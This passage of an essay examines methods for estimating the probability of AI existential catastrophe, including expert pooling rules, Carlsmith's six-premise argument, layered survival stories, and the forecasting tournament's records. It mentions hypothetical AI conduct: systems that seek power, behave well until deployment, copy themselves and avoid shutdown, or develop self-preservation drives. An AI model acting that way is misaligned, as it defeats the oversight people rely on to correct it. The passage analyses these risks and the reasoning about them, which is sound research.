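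Logarithmic pooling can avoid the missing 2.5% by pooling all the outcomes together and rescaling the results to total 100%, as Dietrich and List define it. The result then depends on how the survey divides up the possibilities, as Elkin and Pettigrew show with a weather forecast. For AI, suppose one expert gives 4% to extinction and 8% to a disempowerment that people survive, and another gives 8% and 4%. Both put existential catastrophe at 12%, but pooling their three-way forecasts (extinction, disempowerment or neither) gives 11.4%. The arithmetic mean is 12% however the survey divides the outcomes.

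There is also a guarantee about accuracy. The Brier score of the mean equals the average expert's score minus the spread of the estimates (their average squared distance from the mean). In the five-expert example, the spread is 0.07:

| Brier score (lower is better) | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five experts' scores | 0.107 | 0.722 |
| Mean | 0.037 | 0.653 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.002 | 0.907 |

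Whether or not there is a catastrophe, then, the mean scores better than a randomly chosen expert would on average, which Elkin and Pettigrew count in its favor. Some other forecasts also do this, but the mean's margin is 0.07 in both cases, and any other forecast would have a smaller margin in one of them. The geometric mean of odds scores better than the mean if there is no catastrophe, but worse than the experts do on average if there is one.

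This guarantee is modest, because a random expert may be a poor standard. It also depends on the Brier score. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the geometric mean of odds has the corresponding guarantee. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001% matters. If another credible expert says 20%, that difference matters little for a decision about expected deaths.

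### Extremizing and independent evidence

*Extremizing* a pooled estimate means pushing it away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Squaring the odds in the five-expert example would reduce the pooled probability from 4.8% to 0.25%.

It can be sensible for a combined estimate to be higher than every individual estimate, because a group may know more than any of its members. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each start with a much lower estimate of an event's probability and raise it to 90% because of private evidence. Their combined evidence supports a figure above 90%, but the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 90%.

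If the experts began with the same odds, o₀, and then gathered entirely separate evidence, the correct calculation is:

pooled odds = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀)

Each fraction is the strength of one person's evidence. By this formula, extremizing should push an estimate away from the starting probability, which need not be 50%. Suppose two experts both say 5%. If they started at 50%, each has found strong evidence against catastrophe, and the pooled probability is about 0.3%. But if they started at 1%, each has found evidence for catastrophe, and the pooled probability is about 22%. The usual method pushes estimates away from 50%, so in the second case it would lower the estimate when it should raise it.

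*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) studies groups in which, roughly speaking, each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. It proves that when only the forecasts are known, no method can do substantially better than averaging them in the worst case. When the starting probability is also known, extremizing, which moves the average further from that starting probability, does substantially better. A serious obstacle to extremizing estimates of AI risk is that the people who make them don't agree on a starting probability, and surveys rarely reveal one.

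Extremizing also requires the experts to have at least partly independent information. For two sources that start from 50%, *Every pooling rule has its world* finds that the right power is 2 if their evidence is independent, but 1, meaning no extremizing, if both saw the same evidence. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) recommends giving each forecast less weight when the experts' evidence may overlap, and counting their common starting point only once.

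If the five AI experts were fully independent and the starting probability were 50%, combining their estimates would mean multiplying their odds. The result would be a probability of about 1 in 3.2 million, more than 3,000 times lower than the most skeptical expert's estimate. That would be absurd unless each expert had made a separate discovery about AI.

### Experts who read the same arguments

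A medical example in Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows why overlap matters. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second positive result from an independent test would raise it to about 9%. But if the second test always repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at about 1%.

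Experts on AI risk often know the same essays, experiments and surveys. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that two experts who review the same articles are not independent, even if they reach different conclusions. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for such experts and reserves methods that add evidence together, such as Dempster's and Yager's rules, for independent ones. Disagreement among experts who share the same evidence shows that the evidence is hard to interpret, but doesn't add to it.

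Discussion increases the overlap in forecasters' information. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of close collaborators needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. The average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or none, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), probably because the members' estimates already reflect most of what the team knows. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament exchanged arguments for months before reaching a median of 0.38%, so there is little reason to push that figure closer to zero.

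### Noise, shared errors and opposing camps

Pooling works best against individual noise, meaning errors that push some people's estimates up and others' down. The best pooling rule depends on the form of the noise. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, but half the experts are ten times too high and half are ten times too low, so they answer 10% and 0.1%. The mean of their answers is about 5%, while logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 1%. This is a good reason to prefer logarithmic pooling when honest guesses at the same small quantity differ by factors of ten.

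No rule for combining estimates can remove an error that they all share. If all five experts wrongly assume that laboratories will detect dangerous behavior before releasing a system, all five estimates will be too low, and asking 500 more people who assume the same thing won't help. If the correlation between people's errors were 0.2, the survey's 1,321 answers would be about as informative as five independent ones, by the formula applied earlier to the language models.

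Pooling can also conceal disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the tournament included one group that put the risk at 20% and another that put it at 0.12%. If six people held the first view and five the second, the median would be 20%, and one person changing sides would cut it to 0.12%. With equal numbers on each side, the median and the mean would both be about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds would be 1.7%, although nobody would hold either estimate. A median of 5% could likewise come from five people who all think the risk is about 5%, or from five whose estimates run from 0.1% to 70%.

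## Can the probability be worked out from an argument?

An analyst can divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates, instead of asking people for one overall probability. This shows the reasoning behind the number, so two people who say 5% and 50% can find the step they disagree on. But the choice of steps also affects the answer.

### Carlsmith's six premises

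The standard example is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. It covers only one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody intended them to have, and only the period up to 2070.

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems ("advanced, planning, strategically aware"), which are AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table assumes all the earlier premises are true.

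| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
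| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The two lowest probabilities, for premises 3 and 5, lower it the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected tests to reveal many dangerous systems before release, and liability and public anger to make companies careful. But a system might behave well until deployment, or a company in a race might release it despite the warning signs. On premise 5, a trillion-dollar disaster would cost only about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, so humanity could still be able to fix the problem afterwards.

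The intermediate results are useful because some of them can be tested while people are still alive. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster of this kind by 2070. If one happened and the first four premises proved true, the probability of existential catastrophe would rise from 5% to 38%, the product of the last two steps' probabilities.

Small changes to several premises have a large combined effect. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the overall probability to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind.

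In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new probabilities for the report's six premises. Even if premise 1 were certain, the product would rise only to 7.9%, so the revision probably also reflects greater worry about a later premise, or about disasters that don't fit the argument. Carlsmith had already allowed an extra percentage point or two for such disasters. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if premise 2 were false and they had no strong incentive to. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, provided the individual probabilities are right.

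### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways in which humanity could survive. They describe four:

- A technical plateau, in which the science proves too hard and nobody builds extremely powerful AI. They doubt this because AI may help to improve AI, and because even millions of systems with merely human-level abilities could be dangerous if they ran the economy and controlled weapons.
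- A ban on research that would make AI more powerful, which they call a cultural plateau. Countries and companies in a race have strong reasons to keep going, and the ban would have to last for thousands of years.
- Alignment, in which powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Competition for resources and human attempts to control AI could put the two sides in conflict.
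- Oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Over thousands of years, even a small risk of failure adds up, and each new capability may defeat the existing safeguards.

The four work like slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Humanity is destroyed only if the danger passes through every slice. To estimate that probability, Cappelen and colleagues take the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply. If every layer has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. They give several other examples:

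| Outlook | Chance a technical plateau saves humanity | A ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

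They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four layers a 5% to 25% chance of working, and they put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of preventing catastrophe must give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of doing so to keep the total risk below 5%. This calculation is a good test of whether a person's optimism is consistent, but it doesn't establish the 5%. A skeptic who is 96% sure of a technical plateau can stay below 5% even if they give alignment and oversight no chance of working. They would have to defend the 96%, and the arguments against a plateau matter more here than the multiplication.

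The totals aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years instead of the period to 2070. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a loss of political control to AI on its own.

Despite the change of emphasis, the calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's, because in both a single success is enough to prevent catastrophe. If any of Carlsmith's premises is false, the result is a survival story. If premise 1 is false, for example, nobody can build the dangerous systems in time.

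### Failures that happen together

The 6.25% figure is correct if each layer has a 50% chance of failing *given that the earlier layers have failed*. Someone could easily estimate each layer's chance of failing separately, get 50% for all four, and multiply. That would be correct only if the failures were independent.

Suppose instead that governments and AI companies might prove either competent or incompetent, with equal probability. If they are competent, each layer has a 20% chance of failing, and if they are incompetent, an 80% chance. Considered separately, each layer still fails half the time. But the chance that all four fail is now:

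(0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴) / 2 = 0.206

The risk has more than tripled, from 6.25% to about 21%. Each failure is evidence of incompetence, so it raises the probability we should give to the next failure. The first layer has a 50% chance of failing, and the second, third and fourth have chances of 68%, 76% and 79% if all the layers before them have failed. Multiplying those four numbers gives about 21%. If the layers always failed together, the risk would be 50%.

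The failure of one layer can also make others stronger. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a serious accident might persuade the world to ban more powerful AI, in which case a failure of oversight would make a ban more likely to succeed. If such reactions were reliable, the combined risk could be well below 6.25%. To calculate it, someone has to judge how people would respond to earlier failures, as well as how likely each layer is to fail on its own.

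### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied at most a 25% chance of nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

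The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate the *multiple-stage fallacy*, his term for listing many stages that an outcome requires, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities to get a small number. Someone who looks hard enough can divide almost any event into stages. The Alignment Forum's version of *Multiple stage fallacy* acknowledges that Silver's low estimate in August may still have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was assigning 50% to each late stage, because a candidate who had already passed four stages was clearly stronger than Silver had expected.

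Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main point that each stage needs a probability *conditional* on the earlier ones. For Carlsmith's premise 5, this means imagining a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite safety tests and the threat of lawsuits. Someone who imagines today's regulators responding may be too optimistic, because the disaster would already have shown how poorly the safeguards worked. But a disaster that large might finally make governments act.

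A second source of error is reluctance to give very high probabilities. Suppose a step has an 80% chance of happening, and an analyst splits it into five equally likely parts. Each part should get about 95.6%. If the analyst never goes above 90%, the product is at most 59% instead of 80%. Leaving out other routes to the same outcome also makes the total too low, as in the case of the curious scientist.

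None of this is an objection to multiplication itself. For any three events, the following rule is exact:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Carlsmith knew of the charge and replied, in a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that leaving a claim whole is risky too, because it can hide how many things the claim requires. As a check, Carlsmith reworked the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. Carlsmith admitted that this was a weak test for someone already used to thinking in the original six premises. A better test would ask different people to estimate the total directly and in steps.

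### Steps to disaster and steps to safety

An argument with many steps tends to give its conclusion a low probability. If disaster requires six things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 1.6%. The risk is 98.4% if six things must instead go right to avoid disaster, at the same odds. A person who answers "50%" to each question out of ignorance can reach either number, depending on how an analyst frames the questions.

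*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises this as a serious complaint against Carlsmith's report. The reviewer would ask how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not just how it avoids one particular catastrophe. Reaching that state might require researchers to find a reliable method of alignment, every leading developer to use it, and the method to keep working as systems become more capable. If each of those three has an 80% chance, the probability of success is about 51%.

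The right calculation depends on whether one success is enough. An effective worldwide ban would protect everyone for as long as it lasted, so it belongs in a calculation where any single layer can save humanity. A safe system at one company, however, might not protect anyone from an unsafe system at another. Carlsmith's premises partly allow for this, because premise 4 requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power. The deadline also matters, because avoiding disaster until 2070 is easier than reaching permanent safety. The reviewer's question should therefore give a higher number even if everyone answers it without bias.

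### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued that even people who multiply the probabilities correctly can overestimate the danger if they ignore uncertainty about each step. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Bates asked them to assume that someone invents artificial general intelligence, then asked about Carlsmith's last five steps and an added one, that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.

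Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7% from out-of-control AI. When Bates asked for the total directly, the average was 23.2%. Among the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the stepwise figure was 29.6% and the direct figure was 39.1%. The stepwise result is lower in both cases, as we would expect if the multiple-stage criticism is right, but the gap is far smaller than the difference between Carlsmith's low and high estimates. The sample is also small, and multiplying averages can give a different result from averaging each person's own product.

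Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans have seen no aliens. Bates ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarized all the results with the geometric mean of odds, which gave 1.6%.

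The results are lopsided because a high estimate for one step can't make up for a low estimate for another. Four steps at 60% and a fifth at 10% give a total of 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain. Bates concluded that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world and that funders should spend more on finding out whether it does. A low-risk world and a high-risk one may call for quite different policies.

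But for a decision about expected losses, the mean is the better guide, as it was for the five experts whose estimates ran from 0.1% to 70%. If there are ten equally likely worlds, nine with a 1% risk of extinction and one with a 60% risk, the geometric mean of odds is about 1.6%, the same as Bates's result, but the mean risk is 6.9%. The one dangerous world contributes six of the 6.9 percentage points. Bates acknowledged that the simple mean was much higher than 1.6%, and argued that people should look at the whole distribution instead of any single figure.

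Uncertainty about the probability of each step does not by itself lower the mean estimate of the total probability. If the uncertainties are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. If someone thinks each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 90%, independently of the others, they should give each step 55%. The total is then 0.55⁶, or 2.8%, the same as if each probability were known to be 55%.

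Assuming that a respondent's answers to different steps are independent can greatly change the result. If one respondent gives 90% to every step and another gives 20%, multiplying each person's answers yields 53% and 0.006%, with a mean of 27%. Drawing each step at random from either person, as Bates's method does, lowers the mean to 2.8%, because most of the simulated forecasters are pessimistic about some steps and optimistic about others, unlike either real respondent. Bates called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The 1.6% therefore describes the spread of answers in a small survey better than it measures the risk, and it would be a mistake to use it as a probability in a cost-benefit analysis.

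### Models with more than one route

Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a model with two routes to catastrophe. It has four components:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the probability that AI then takes over the most important decisions, with no way for humans to interfere.
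- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the probability that its goals are good at first but can't be corrected when circumstances change.

Their formula adds the two routes:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four components are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. The survival stories gave only 6.25% with the same four inputs because any one success was enough for survival. In this model, people who have lost control to AI need both good initial goals in the AI and the ability to correct them.

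Growiec and Prettner show that very different beliefs can give similar total probabilities. The last column below applies their formula to a world in which AI has already taken over.

| Illustration | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | P(doom) | P(doom) after a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 75% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 65% |
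| "Grok Will Know Better" | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Someone with the beliefs in the second row should work hard to prevent a takeover, while someone with those in the third would gain much less from preventing one because they expect it to go well.

Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs to match totals that well-known people have given in public, and knew of no expert estimates of the four components, so the match is not evidence that the totals are right. The model also leaves out deliberate misuse. In the model, every takeover by AI with bad goals leads to doom, with no chance that people recover control.

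Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, pay more attention to recovery. Their analysis, dated October 2026, distinguishes a civilization-scale catastrophe from three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and disempowerment. They divide the probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

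Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes after a catastrophe. The second part covers cases without a disaster, such as a gradual transfer of authority to AI that people can never reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, because they don't think their framework can supply them.

The equation shows that the LEAP experts' median of 10% for mass death by 2100, given rapid AI progress, is a poor guide to existential risk. If humanity had a 90% chance of recovering from mass death, the first part would be only 1%. If there were also a 12% chance of a peaceful but permanent loss of control, the total would be 13%, higher than the probability of mass death. The panel's median is compatible with both assumptions.

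Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging a safety measure by Q alone. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and Q is 90%, so the risk of a catastrophe with an existential outcome is 1%. A new safeguard prevents most of the milder catastrophes and a few of the worst, reducing the first risk to 2% and the second to 0.8%. Humanity is safer, even though Q has fallen from 90% to 60% because the remaining catastrophes are harder to recover from.

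## Do forecasting records show whose estimates to trust?

Someone still has to estimate the probability of each step in an argument before multiplying them, so it matters whose judgment is good. But if a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it, and many published estimates run to 2100, when few of the people who made them will be alive.

The missing score also distorts incentives. Suppose a tournament promises to pay forecasters in 2101 according to their Brier scores, and one of them thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100. That forecaster can collect only if humanity survives, in which case a forecast of q scores q², and lower scores are better. The most profitable forecast is therefore 0%, whatever the forecaster believes, even though the Brier score normally rewards honesty.

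### Paying people to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the substitute that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used in 2022. The organizers divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. They ask each forecaster to predict the other team's median forecast, and pay more for closer predictions.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* offers the intuition that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to give. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write "zero" without doing any research, and none of them would gain by changing their answer. But if they know that one of them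 always does the research, and they expect research to lead any careful person to the same figure, the other two must also do the research to win the prize.

That last expectation is doubtful for AI, because careful people who study the risk for months reach very different estimates. A superforecaster who privately believes the risk is 5%, but knows that most other superforecasters put it below 1%, will earn more by reporting less than 1%. Karger and colleagues recognize this danger and reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from others with strong records. For AI risk, this reply depends on a good short-run record making someone reliable about 2100, which is the point in dispute.

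Private information causes a similar problem. An employee who has seen alarming test results inside an AI company has an incentive to leave them out of the forecast if nobody on the other team could know about them. Large teams help when information is obscure, but not when it is secret. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

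Rewarding people for predicting the forecasts of a superforecaster panel seems to make them try. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes by predicting the actual results, a second competed by predicting the panel's forecasts, and a third could win prizes only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which took account of how uncertain people said they were, those predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the results. The study tested only forecasts less than four weeks ahead.

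A test on harder questions gave a more mixed result. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths under 13 possible policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly. But their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021 if policy did not change. Actual deaths were just under 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. In a survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though usually not by much.

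A good reciprocal score therefore shows that someone understands what other forecasters think. The tournament's best reciprocal scorers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe than the rest. They may have understood the dangers better, or they may just have been better at predicting what other forecasters would say. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that the approach would be worth using even if it improved judgments only one to five years ahead.

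### What the 2022 forecasters got right

The other substitute is to see how the same people did on questions that already have answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions did, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and clean energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compares the probabilities that the two groups had given to the AI progress that occurred:

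| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. How far this should shift our trust toward the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, we could multiply the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters', which would favor the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

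The experts had no such advantage on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts had predicted 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI happened to progress fast.

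Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. It did not outperform the trend rule, though there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

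The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Forecasters could do well on such questions by expecting more of the same, so their scores are weak evidence of who would notice in advance that a trend was about to break, which is the skill that matters most for an unprecedented catastrophe.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, several on closely related subjects, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result undermines the common argument for adopting the superforecasters' 0.38% because they are good at forecasting. It doesn't support the highest estimates either. Trusting only the tournament's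 AI experts would still give a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, far below the figures that alarmed the public in September 2026.

### Eight weeks of argument

Being right about the speed of AI progress would settle the dispute over AI risk only if the dispute were about speed. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI risk skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

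*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The table shows each side's median answers.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
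| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two sides almost agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century. If all the risk in the skeptics' 0.12% estimate came from such AI, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise the estimate only to about 0.13%. Impressive results on mathematics benchmarks therefore give the skeptics little reason to worry, unless the results also lead them to expect AI to take over from humans sooner. The two sides' estimates of when that would happen were 405 years apart.

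The skeptics look much more concerned in the last row. "Severe harm" included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, so in many of these futures people would survive and could recover. But the 0.12% figure does not summarize the skeptics' view of AI over the next thousand years, the timescale relevant to questions such as whether humans will settle other stars.

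The participants also looked for *cruxes*, short-run questions whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theory, while its absence would somewhat reassure the concerned side. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

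This sounds like stubbornness on both sides, but much of it follows from the arithmetic of probability. A person's estimate today must be at least the probability of a discovery multiplied by the estimate they would have after it:

P(catastrophe) ≥ P(discovery) × P(catastrophe, given the discovery)

If a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% would raise that estimate to 10% after some discovery, they must now think the discovery is at most 1.2% likely. In general, someone with a very low estimate can't expect to see evidence that would raise it a lot. If such evidence did arrive, the skeptic would have good reason to make a very large change.

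Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, and the skeptics about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities were weak cruxes for both sides. This limits what we can learn from the 38-question study, because the superforecasters' worst misses were on benchmark scores.

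Different starting assumptions lay behind the cruxes. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned side began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned side also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

### Does failing to persuade count against an argument?

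In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the project, one reader argued that the arguments for high risk must be weak if they did not persuade careful people with good forecasting records. Another, who had taken part, objected that the organizers had picked these skeptics because they were skeptical. Their records also came from geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and several participants who were concerned about AI risk had records as good or better. A member of the skeptical group replied that the result was still somewhat informative, since skeptics who found flaws in their early thinking could have raised their estimates by a few percentage points.

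I find no reason to apply this test to only one side.

The skeptics also failed to persuade most of the concerned participants. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Another commenter thought the definition of catastrophe was too narrow. They expected only about a quarter of existential catastrophes from an AI takeover to meet it, because AI systems could take permanent control while the economy grew and many people stayed alive. Someone with that view would put the full risk from a takeover at about four times the figure the project would have recorded.

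Perhaps many experts disagree because they haven't encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, and found two clusters of opinion. Those in one saw AI as a controllable tool that we can always switch off, while those in the other expected advanced AI to behave like an agent and develop drives such as self-preservation. About 63% of the experts knew at most the name of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

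The experts who knew less about such ideas tended to be less worried. Of those who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which could also produce this correlation. Only about 10% of the people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers who did came from the fellowship program that supported the study. Field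 also gave participants a short passage to read, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article, and none of the passages clearly changed their views.

The 2023 project is a stronger test of Field's explanation. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and by the end the skeptics could summarize the other side's case well, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance may explain why some AI researchers dismiss the risk, but it doesn't explain why those skeptics' estimates stayed low.

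### AI forecasters

AI systems can now build forecasting records much faster than people can. A raw score means little unless we know how hard the questions were, so we can only rank forecasters against each other, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points per question. In spring 2026, they led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, which could be chance. They did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (December 2026) reports another statistical tie in the next comparison, on questions from May to August, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question.

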